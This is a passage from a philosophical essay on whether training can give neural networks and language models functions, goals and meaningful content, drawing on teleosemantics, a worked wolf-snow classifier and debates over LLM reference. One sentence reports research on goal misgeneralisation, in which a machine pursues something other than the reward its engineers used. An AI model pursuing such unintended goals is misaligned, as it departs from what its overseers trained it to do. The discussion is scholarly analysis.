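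Consciousness doesn't seem to be enough for intentionality either. Searle says that a pain is conscious but not about anything beyond itself, whereas hearing a knock at the door is about the knock, so something other than consciousness must explain the difference. The feel of an experience may also fail to settle exactly what it is about, since a horse and a schmorse could look the same to Jones. Searle denies that content depends on relations to things outside the mind, so he can reply that Jones has the same thought on both planets. Philosophers who think that Jones's thoughts are about horses because he grew up among horses won't accept that reply.

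Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content in terms of functions, treats consciousness as separate from content. Dennett agrees insofar as he regards consciousness as an advanced product of mental life, not its foundation. On these theories, we can say that a frog made a mistake about a seed without first deciding whether frogs are conscious. Searle would have to decide that first, and he is unsure what to say even about grasshoppers and fleas.

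Searle could object that functions provide only as-if intentionality, so that a frog's state is about food only in the figurative sense in which a lawn is thirsty. But a selected function is a fact about the past, like a fossil's origin. Grass closes its pores when water is short, and a follower of Millikan might say that some signal in a dry lawn really does represent drought, although the lawn feels nothing. Anyone who finds this absurd, as Burge probably would, has a reason to require more than a function. That isn't yet a reason to think the further requirement is consciousness, since Burge himself proposes perceptual constancy.

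For teleosemantic theorists, whether the robot's intentionality is derived depends on how its states got their functions. If a state has its function only because the engineers intended it to, its content is derived, even if the robot turns out to be conscious. But the state that tracks the scavengers might have original intentionality if it acquired its function through the robot's own successes and failures. Dretske thought that an artefact could gain original intentionality through this kind of learning.

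## Can training give a machine a target its makers did not assign?

Engineers who build a burglar alarm decide what its circuit will respond to, whereas those who train a machine choose some examples and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts the machine to improve its score. The machine may come to respond to something that none of them thought of. Whether it is then supposed to respond to that thing, and so can get it wrong, depends on whether training is the kind of history that gives a thing a function.

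### Adjusting the weights

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, into another, such as a probability for each possible label. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the training of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories:

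- The network receives a photograph and gives each category a probability.
- The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and calculates a score. The training objective is to improve this score.
- For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given a better score, and moves the weight a little in that direction. This is called gradient descent.
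- The program repeats these steps with more photographs, and the network gradually becomes more likely to give the correct label the highest probability.

A hypothetical network for telling wolves from dogs has one weight, w, and can detect only snow. Its output is w if the photograph shows snow and 0 if it doesn't, and any output above 0.5 counts as "wolf". The training objective is to minimise the squared difference between the output and the label, which is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog.

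Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the first photograph shows a wolf in snow. The squared difference is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and its slope is −2(1 − 0.5) = −1, so raising w reduces the squared difference. If the program moves w against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, w becomes 0.6 and the squared difference falls to 0.16. If the next photograph shows a dog in snow, the slope is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so w drops to 0.48.

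The labellers have given the program 500 photographs labelled "wolf", 480 of them showing snow, and 500 labelled "dog", 20 of them showing snow. The snowy wolf photographs push w up and the snowy dog photographs push it down. The pushes balance when 480(1 − w) = 20w, so w settles at around 0.96. The network now calls every snowy photograph a wolf and every other photograph a dog. It labels 960 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, although nothing in it responds to animals.

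### What could the "wolf" output be for?

Suppose the labellers made some mistakes, and ten of the snowy photographs labelled "wolf" actually show huskies. The network's errors then depend on what its "wolf" output is for:

| What the output is for | Wrongly called "wolf" | Missed | An example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting wolves | 30 | 20 | Any husky in snow |
| Reporting what the labellers called wolves | 20 | 20 | A husky in snow that they labelled "dog" |
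| Reporting snow | 0 | 0 | None in these photographs |

The makers wanted the network to report wolves. But the ten huskies mislabelled as wolves raised the weight just as real wolves did, so training didn't favour wolves over what the labellers took to be wolves. If the target is whatever training favoured, the labels are a better candidate than the animals.

Snow is also a candidate, for the same reason that "something small, dark and moving" was a candidate for what the frog sees. The network responds only to snow, and it doesn't do so as a means of responding to wolves in Neander's sense, since wolves don't cause snow. Someone who follows Millikan would look instead at what made the "wolf" output successful, which is that the photograph had the label "wolf". It may be best to apply the two approaches to different parts of the system. In a larger network, an early stage might detect snow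 and a later one turn this into the answer "wolf". Given a photograph of a husky in snow, the early stage would be right to detect snow, but the later stage would give the wrong answer.

In 2016 the computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately built a classifier that relied on snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, for a paper called *Why Should I Trust You?* They trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They then showed 27 graduate students its answers to ten more. It got eight right, but called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students said they trusted it. After seeing which parts of the photographs it relied on, only three did. The classifier worked as its designers intended, yet everyone involved counted the two answers as errors, because its supposed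 job was to tell the animals apart.

### Is training a form of selection?

Some engineers train networks with evolutionary algorithms, which closely resemble natural selection. A program might start with 100 networks with random weights, score them all on the same photographs, delete the worst 50, and copy the others with small random changes. After many rounds, the remaining networks descend from ones that scored well. These networks compete, are copied and form lineages, so they seem to meet even the traditional requirement that a thing must be a reproduction to have a function.

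Gradient descent usually works on a single network, so the snow weight's successive values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.48 never competed with each other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) nevertheless treats such training as artificial selection, because weights that reduce error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. The paper acknowledges that mutations are random whereas a training program moves weights towards lower error, but argues that this makes no difference to theories of content, since either process provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. It seems right that randomness doesn't matter, since hearts would still be for pumping blood if helpful mutations had been more common than harmful ones.

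The lack of a population is a more serious difference. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that something like selection happens inside a large network, where gradient descent strengthens patterns of weights that reduce error and weakens others. These patterns may compete to some extent. If the wolf network could also detect the shape of ears, its ear weights would grow more slowly once it could predict most of the labels from snow, because less error would remain to correct. Garson counts retention without copying as selection, so this competition might satisfy his theory if the remaining error is the sort of shared resource it requires.

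Butlin accepts that learning and natural selection are only partly alike and avoids relying on the word "selection", but he points out that both involve an environment that provides inputs, outputs that affect that environment, and feedback that determines which features stay. In natural selection the feedback changes how common a trait is in a population, while in learning it changes a single system. In both cases, a feature's function is the effect that caused it to stay. This fits the snow weight, which stayed high because it had brought the network's outputs closer to the labels.

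Boorse's leaking hose also keeps leaking because of the leak's effects, so feedback learning must have something the hose lacks if it is to create functions. Butlin notes that learning can build complex adaptations and helps systems achieve results reliably. He adds that every real form of learning either evolved or was designed, and so has a function itself, which should make us more confident that what it produces has functions too. This supports the case for animals, whose learning evolved, but for machines it relies again on the designers' purposes.

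A network's states may not be about anything, even if training gives them functions. For a state to be about something, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also requires a mapping between that state and some state of affairs outside the system, and the mapping must help the system perform its function. The snow detector could meet this requirement, because it helps the network match the labels only by corresponding to what is in the photographs.

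*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that teleosemantics can explain the content of states that a system already uses to guide its behaviour. But it argues that the theory can't also explain how such a system first arose, because the idea of a mechanism selected for the right use already presupposes such a system. A large network typically starts with random weights, so at first its later stages make no sensible use of what the earlier ones detect. This would be a serious problem if the first adjustment had to produce a representation, but it is less serious if training develops the detector and its use together, with no exact moment at which the network starts to represent snow.

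### Why Dretske insisted on learning

In conditioning, unlike in AlexNet's training, nobody shows the learner the right answer. Dretske's rat had to press the lever and get food before its inner state C, which indicated the light, came to control its paws.

Dretske wanted the content of a state to help explain behaviour, and he thought neither design nor evolution could give it that role. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must contain some state that tracks the season. But the success of earlier plants explains why that state changes the flowers' colour, just as an engineer's knowledge explains why a thermostat's strip turns on the heating. In the rat's case, the link between its own inner state and the light explains why that state affects its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later stopped requiring learning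 for content in general but still required it for content that can explain behaviour.

Dennett objects that it isn't clear why learning has to establish the connection when evolution or design could establish the same one. Butlin replies that without this requirement, thermostats and scarlet gilias would count as agents, though he admits this reply is not fully satisfying. He suggests that an agent may need some independence from the information that went into its original form.

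AlexNet seems to meet Dretske's conditions. During training, some pattern of activity inside it comes to occur with pictures of pandas, and training makes this pattern produce the answer "panda" because it occurs with those pictures. Butlin treats this as an objection, since it implies that AlexNet is an agent even though it only labels pictures. But someone who only wants to know whether training can produce representations might welcome the result.

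Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and something artificial can't be a product of learning. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes between a system acquiring a representational state and a state the system already has becoming representational. Engineers could therefore build a machine with states that are bound to become representations later. This fits the rat, which had state C before training and learned only how to use it.

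Copying is a harder case for Dretske. An engineer can copy AlexNet's weights onto another computer. The second network has not learned anything, so on a strict reading of his requirement it doesn't represent pandas in the way that explains behaviour. Yet it gives the same answers as the first network, apparently for the same reasons. A selected-effects theorist can say that the copy inherits its functions, as a kitten inherits the functions of its eyes.

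### Shea's theory and the choice of objective

Nicholas Shea's theory is intended to cover learning as well as evolution. It relies on what he calls task functions. A system has the task function of producing some outcome if it produces that outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions, and if at least one of the following is true:

- natural selection has favoured producing the outcome;
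- learning from feedback has strengthened the tendency to produce it;
- the system is an organism, and producing the outcome has helped it to survive; or
- someone designed the system to produce it.

Shea gives a list because a single broad formula like Wright's would also assign a function to the leaking hose. He includes design because designed systems behave in similar ways, but he leaves it out of his explanation of original intentionality because design depends on what a designer had in mind.

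These sources of function can conflict. A rat may learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates its brain's reward centres. Learning gives the rat a task function that does not help it survive and that natural selection would not have favoured. Training might similarly give a machine a function that its makers would not have wanted.

The wolf network is a poor candidate for having the task function of identifying wolves, because its success isn't robust. If someone shows it 100 wolves photographed in summer, it will get every one wrong. Shea thinks robustness comes in degrees, and that representational explanations are less useful when robustness is low.

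He also imagines a simple robot that travels along a line to a position set by a number in its memory. The number changes at random until the robot stops at a power point, where recharging prevents further changes. From then on, the robot returns to that spot. If a fault makes it stop half a metre short, it has failed to reach the power point, even though no engineer chose that destination.

But the engineers chose the rule that recharging fixes the number, just as the makers of the wolf network chose its objective and its labels. A critic can say that any function that comes from training still comes from the makers. Millikan's notion of a derived function seems to support this. The octopus's pattern gets its function from the mechanism that controls its skin. If the snow weight likewise gets its function from the training program, and the program got its function from engineers, then the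 weight's function depends on what the engineers wanted.

Shea thinks that feedback can also give a function directly. People in an experiment might learn to press a particular key because it earns them money. The money explains why they now press the key, and why money rewards people is a separate question. By the same reasoning, agreement with the labels explains why the snow weight is high, whatever the reason for using those labels. The critic can reply that, for a machine, the reason for using those labels determines whether its function is borrowed.

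### What selective breeding shows

Selective breeding is a useful test of the critic's argument, because breeders choose the objective but the results are animals. A farmer may choose a cow's parents for their milk, but nobody thinks her heart is for pumping blood only because the farmer wants it to. Hearts had that function long before there were farmers, and calves with bad hearts tend to die whatever the farmer prefers. A network has no function of its own before anyone trains it, so a fairer comparison would be a trait that has spread only because of breeders.

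Suppose a shepherd breeds each generation from the ten dogs in a hundred that round up sheep fastest. After 30 generations, the dogs have become unusually good at detecting movement at the edge of their vision, though the shepherd has never thought about their eyes. On the selected-effects theory, detecting such movement is a function of their visual system, because dogs that were better at it left more offspring. The shepherd's choices were part of the dogs' environment, just as a hard winter would be. If a dog's visual system signals movement when nothing has moved, that is therefore an error, and it would still be one if the shepherd died and the dogs ran wild. By contrast, what counted as an error for the coin detector changed when a new owner in Panama wanted different coins.

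Animals with minds also do a lot of selecting in nature. Flowers have bright colours partly because bees visited the ones they could find, but the flowers' functions don't belong to the bees. Darwin pointed out that many owners changed their breeds without meaning to, simply by keeping their best animals. This is a problem for a critic who might say that breeders differ from bees because they intend to change the breed. It would be strange if the function of a sheepdog's eyesight became borrowed when a shepherd first wrote down a breeding plan.

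So the makers' choice of objective doesn't show that they assigned every function that results from training. Nobody chose the dogs' sensitivity to movement or the network's sensitivity to snow, although the shepherd chose fast herding and the network's makers chose agreement with the labels. If a trained machine has natural targets, they are more likely to be things it came to track while being trained towards its objective than the objective itself.

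The critic still has one way to distinguish the network from the dog. The dog's eyes help keep it alive, whereas the snow detector does nothing to maintain the network. This difference matters on the organisational account of function, but not on the selected-effects theory, which explains the function of the dog's eyesight without appeal to the dog's own good.

### Functions and goals

Butlin thinks supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct answers, can give a network functions but not goals, while reinforcement learning can give it both. In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on what it did. His example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games using changes in the score as its reward.

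DQN estimates the total future reward of taking action *a* in situation *s*, written Q(*s*, *a*). After each action, the training program adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error,

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where R is the reward just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that reduces the value of later rewards.

A robot at a junction can turn left or right. Turning left earns 3 points and ends the game. Turning right earns nothing but leads to a door, and opening the door earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. The first time the robot opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the robot turns right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning right rises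 to 2.25. If the robot keeps trying both routes, the estimate for turning right approaches 9 and the estimate for turning left approaches 3. The robot then turns right because this lets it open the door later.

Butlin thinks this is what it takes to have a goal. AlexNet doesn't meet the condition, because its answers don't affect which picture it receives next, and its training wouldn't reflect the effect if they did. He thinks a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent either, though further training by reinforcement might make it one.

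On Butlin's view, a system's goals depend on its history. If engineers stop DQN from learning, it is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does. But if they use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate DQN perfectly, the imitator isn't an agent. This is a little hard to accept, since the imitator presses the same buttons, and does so because those buttons led to high scores when DQN pressed them. Butlin replies that only DQN's own training was sensitive to the connection between moves and scores, since the imitator's training would have worked equally well on a record of pointless moves.

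Engineers usually choose the reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the critic's objection. But it leaves the machine to work out more of how to earn that reward, and sometimes the machine learns the wrong goal. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes research on this "goal misgeneralisation", in which a machine keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward engineers used in training.

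### Imposed ends and observers' descriptions

Fourie argues that the ends of AI systems come from outside, through design, training and use. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves, as an oak does when it grows. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and Fourie thinks that AI systems are like beds in this respect. People may impose different ends on them at different levels, and these ends can conflict. Fourie accepts that such systems can have complicated internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but only within limits that people have imposed.

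Fourie classes training with design without considering how much training resembles breeding. An apple tree bred for sweetness still grows from within, so people can choose an outcome without imposing an end from outside. Fourie could reply that the tree was already a living thing with ends of its own, whereas silicon has no tendency towards recognising wolves. That is true, but the selected-effects theory doesn't require the materials to have such a tendency, just as the carbon in an eye has no tendency towards seeing.

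Fourie also allows for behaviour that nobody imposed, which he explains as a chance-like meeting of separate causes, such as a training method and the conditions of use. The wolf network's reliance on snow was only partly an accident of this kind. So many of the wolves happened to be photographed in snow, but training then raised the snow weight because snow went with the label "wolf", which is the kind of explanation that separates functions from side effects.

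Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that we can objectively measure whether a machine has a goal. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze fits this definition. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

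A test based on fit gives the strange result that the wolf network's target is snow. The hypothesis that it reports snow predicts all 1,000 of its answers correctly, compared with 960 for what the labellers called wolves and 950 for wolves. But snow fits best only because the network is never wrong on that hypothesis. If the best fit always fixed the target, every instrument's target would be whichever one gave it the fewest mistakes.

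Rajcic and Søgaard also consider looking inside the machine. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. Its examples were networks that had learned from different kinds of training signal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method doesn't settle how specific a goal is either.

They may be right about both methods, but on a historical theory the goal depends on what happened during training. A machine's training history can be much easier to study than a frog's ancestry, because engineers can keep the photographs, the labels and a record of every adjustment. They can also retrain the network after removing the snow from half of the wolf photographs and see whether it still comes to rely on snow. Such experiments would not remove every ambiguity. If every snowy photograph also had a white lower half, training favoured responding to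 snow and to whiteness equally, and the records could not show which the network was supposed to detect.

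## Do a language model's words and internal states mean anything in their own right?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from an enormous amount of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Paris is, and the answer is "Paris is in France". We can ask three things about this answer:

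- Does the sentence have its ordinary public meaning, so that it is about Paris and is true because Paris is in France?
- Does the model mean anything by it, as a teacher does when she tells a pupil where Paris is?
- Does any state inside the model have content? For example, does one represent where Paris is?

The answer for a model's words can differ from the answer for its internal states. A tourist who reads out the Finnish for "Paris is in France", thinking it is a request for coffee, produces a true sentence about Paris but doesn't mean that Paris is in France. A homing pigeon with a loft in Paris has no sentences, but on Millikan's theory something in its brain may represent where the loft is. So someone could accept that a chatbot's sentence is true and still deny that the model meant it.

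### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, don't think the first two questions can come apart in this way for language models. They argue that:

- words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions;
- language models don't have intentions of that kind; and
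- their outputs therefore have no literal meaning.

They support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would probably say that her statement is false. If so, what she said depends on the kind of bat she had in mind, even though no listener could have guessed it.

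"Paris" is ambiguous too, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A teacher who says that Paris is in France is thinking of the French capital. If nothing in a language model picks out one city as that thought does, then on this argument there is no fact about which Paris its output refers to, and so no fact about whether the output is true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which dialect she is speaking. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and when she says "bat", she means the animal if a thought containing the first concept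 leads her to say it.

They base the second premise on how the models work. A program first splits text into tokens, which are often fragments such as "ea", chosen because they are frequent, not because they mean anything. Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same one whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and it is given no information about which of these its numbers stand for.

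The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Jumbly Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models then replace each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors around it. In a simplified model, each vector might have two numbers, one for animals and one for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" is (2, 0) and "umpire" is (0, 2). If the model averages each word with its neighbour, "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) next to "cave" and (0.5, 1.5) next to "umpire". The model can therefore treat the two uses differently, although this doesn't show that either vector is about bats.

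Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that after "Paris is in" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and "Texas" 0.1. If engineers raise a setting called temperature to 2, the program takes the square roots of these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.75 and 0.25. About one answer in four would then be "Texas". Sita might choose between several wordings, but they would all express the same belief.

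At a temperature of 0.7, close to the settings reported to work best, "France" has a probability of about 0.96. Even though the last step is slightly random, earlier steps may still have favoured the right country for a reason, just as a nervous pupil who sometimes gives the wrong answer may still know where Paris is.

### Borrowing a name from other people

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's mind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) uses the example of someone who says "John is in Paris". Examining only the speaker won't reveal what "Paris" refers to, because that depends on the speaker's relations to the world, such as a chain of use that leads back to the city.

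*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) applies externalism to language models. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is all she believes about him, and in fact Gödel proved it. Yet when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she seems to say something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model's training text also consists of words with histories of use, so perhaps the model's words refer for the same reason.

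Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of such chains, thought they also require an intention to use the name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they aren't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't put it into words. It might be only an intention to take part in the community's language. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument against it either.

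Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak English doesn't settle which sense of "bat" someone means. They agree that Lucy's intention is slight, but say it depends on a concept of Peano that she acquired from the website. She would need a second concept if she later named her own aardvark Peano, and they think a language model has neither concept.

Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer, without any intention being required, to whatever was the dominant cause of a body of information it received in training, even if most of that information is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this picks out the wrong person when many people share a name, as the millions of people called Muhammad do. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the proposal implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another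 Muhammad his credit score.

The objection assumes that a model has a single body of information for each spelling. If the surrounding words can separate the two kinds of bat, they might also separate the boxer from the customer. A more serious problem is that most effects don't represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever need some reason to say that what a model has stored represents Paris at all. A function could provide that reason.

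### Words that have jobs

Grindrod argues that we should ask what gives words their meaning, not what gives thoughts theirs. Speakers' intentions may have been needed to establish a language's conventions without being needed every time someone follows them.

One theory Grindrod applies comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished two kinds of people who use a name. Some know the thing itself and can add to what others know about it. The rest only take in what is said about it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". On this view, language models use every name in the second way. Evans required an intention to join in the use of a particular name, but Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events could settle what an ambiguous name referred to. For example, if the conversation moves on to the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" would have referred to the city in France.

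The other theory, Millikan's, holds that a word gets its function from its history of use, not from the state of mind of whoever produces it. People keep using the word "Paris" partly because it gets listeners to think of Paris, which is useful to both speaker and listener. A statement's function is to produce a true belief, which it does by corresponding to a state of affairs. So "Paris is in France" is true if Paris is in France, whatever its producer was thinking.

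An ant might happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of this sentence. The trail would be meaningless, because the function of those words has nothing to do with why the ant walked that way. A language model, by contrast, learned from a record of words serving their functions. Grindrod argues that it produces a word such as "France" because it has become sensitive to what led people to use that word, including the correspondence between sentences and the world. He thinks the output of a much simpler program, which looks only at the previous word, wouldn't be meaningful because the program's analysis is too shallow.

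Millikan's theory may not require any analysis. A photocopier does none, yet a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's book means. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models to copiers for this reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves the meaning of a text that somebody wrote, whereas a model produces new text. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on the English texts, so its outputs don't depend on what the words mean.

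But the copier would also make the same marks whichever language Carson had written in. An externalist can say that the model's words, like the photocopies, would mean one thing in England and another in the imaginary community. The objection that the model's sentences are new seems better, but it can't be decisive either. When software puts together a message on a station's departure board that the 9.15 to Leeds is running late, the message is about the train even if nobody has ever composed that exact sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that engineers decided what every message would mean. But English speakers had already settled what the language model's words and grammar mean, and it isn't clear why that should count for less.

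They argue that users give the outputs "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because only that would be relevant. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly places all meaning on the human side, and holds that better technology couldn't change this. Ersatz meaning could explain why chatbots are useful. But passengers don't seem to pretend anything when they read a departure board, and Grindrod's answer to the first question looks more plausible.

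### Does the model mean anything by its words?

Grindrod leaves the second question open, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object to using his argument to answer it. They argue that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it doesn't show that the models intentionally make words correspond to the world, so it gives no reason to credit them with a mind. This seems right. On Millikan's theory, the tourist's Finnish sentence is about Paris because of how Finnish speakers have used those words, and we can't tell from this what she was trying to say.

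Philosophers disagree about what a language model would need in order to mean something by its words. According to Freire and colleagues, Montemayor denied that GPT-3, an early large language model, had communicative intentions, because it had no goals in communicating and couldn't take part in a joint activity. Attah replies that models might have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom to choose among possible expressions. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a pair of dice has 36 possible outcomes and doesn't mean anything by them.

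Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intention makes the second question depend on the third. On their view, Sita means that there is an animal in the window if a thought with that content explains what she says. So if an internal state with the content that Paris is in France explained why a model produced that sentence, the model would seem to have the sort of intention they require. They deny that models have such states, but their argument from tokens and vectors doesn't establish this. Sita's thoughts presumably depend on neurons, and nothing in a neuron's firing marks it as being about bats either.

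### Can the internal states be about the world?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, so it is hard to see how the learner could find out what any of the symbols stand for. A model that learns only from text seems to be in a similar position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models can escape it. They separate five things that people call grounding, which are connections between a representation and

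- things in the world;
- sensory or motor states;
- other words;
- the shared understanding of people in conversation; or
- a store of knowledge.

They think only the first kind solves Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but considers the problem unsolved.

As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view, an internal state is grounded in this sense if it has the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition doesn't require eyes or a body. People can think about Aristotle although they are linked to him only through texts and testimony, and a model is linked to Paris through people who have been there.

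To meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and a program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Suppose 70 of the 100 texts that mention a certain village put it in the wrong country. A model that learns only to predict text does best by giving the wrong country a probability of 0.7. If raters then check its answers against a map, the adjustments will favour the right country. Any internal state that helps the model answer correctly is kept partly because of where the village is.

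Feedback favours the truth only as far as the raters know it. If they rely on memory and share the common mistake, training will favour that mistake, much as training the wolf network favoured what its labellers called wolves. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model might acquire a standard of correctness from examples in a user's message, or from many records of a game such as noughts and crosses. Examples in a message are a less convincing source of function because they don't normally change the model's weights, so it is unclear what has been selected.

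Grindrod doubts that feedback could give content to a model that had none, since models were already impressive without feedback. But a small change can be enough to give a state a function. Dretske's rat already had a certain brain state, and training gave that state a function by putting it to use. Feedback could do the same for a state that a model already has.

It is less clear whether predicting text could be enough by itself. Grindrod thinks it couldn't, because a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related question of whether models might succeed equally well if their states had no connection to the world. Neither point shows that the states of a model trained on real languages aren't about anything. A more direct worry is that if every text put Paris in Spain, a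 state that tracked its true location would make the predictions worse. So prediction seems to favour states that match what people write about Paris, and these match the facts only because people mostly write the truth.

### Changing the board inside a network

Experimenters can test whether a network uses an internal state by altering that state and observing the network's behaviour. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-like network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal state that corresponded to the positions of the discs on the board, and changing this state changed the network's behaviour.

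Intervening on a model's internal states matters because information can be present in something that makes no use of it. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but the tree makes no use of that information. Gurnee and Tegmark found patterns in Llama-2, a family of language models, that correspond to places and times. Finding such a pattern for Paris shows that researchers can extract the city's location from the model, but not that the model uses the pattern to answer questions about Paris.

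In an invented version of the Othello experiment, a move to one corner is legal only because a certain disc is black. The experimenters leave the list of past moves unchanged but alter the network's internal state to match a board on which that disc is white. In 90 trials out of 100, the network stops predicting the corner move. Random changes of the same size have this effect in only 5. This would be good evidence that the network uses the state as a record of the board.

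But the experiment wouldn't show what the state is for. A network with the same weights could in principle arise by accident, like Swampman. It would give the same experimental result, but none of its states would have a function on the selected-effects theory. To tell whether the trained network's state has a function, researchers would need to know whether training kept the state because it matched the board. This is plausible in Othello, since the rules make the legal moves depend on where the discs are. It is less clear for Paris, because what people write about a city can be wrong.

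### "It was only trained to predict the next word"

People often use a model's origin as a reason to deny that it understands or knows anything. *Asymmetric Communication* cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who stresses that language models are fundamentally next-token predictors and thinks it is misleading to describe their outputs in terms of language and understanding.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of argument the etiological strategy. A user might explain a chatbot's answer by saying that it knows where Paris is. The sceptic offers another causal explanation, which mentions text, weights and prediction but not knowledge. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is a serious challenge but doesn't settle the matter, and that such arguments tend to beg the question. An explanation that doesn't mention knowledge rules out knowledge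 only if knowledge couldn't consist in the things the explanation does mention. A neuroscientist could also explain a teacher's answer without using the word "know".

The word "only" is also misleading. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, and by doing so it has produced eyes. Grindrod points out that networks trained on prediction become able to track things that nobody marked in the text. In one well-known result, the step from the vector for "man" to that for "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although the training text didn't label any word as masculine or feminine. Researchers have also trained small networks to read grammatical roles from the internal states of a language model called BERT. We therefore can't learn everything that a model's states respond to from its training objective alone.

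Other sceptics argue from models' mistakes, such as some models' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry". But Grzankowski and colleagues note that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. The mistake is then more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

They conclude that we can sometimes credit models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, if we understand these in an undemanding way, but that we should be more careful about consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) seems more sceptical. It accepts that models have rich internal representations but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions, and it would reserve words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. The two may differ mainly over how much the word "belief" implies.

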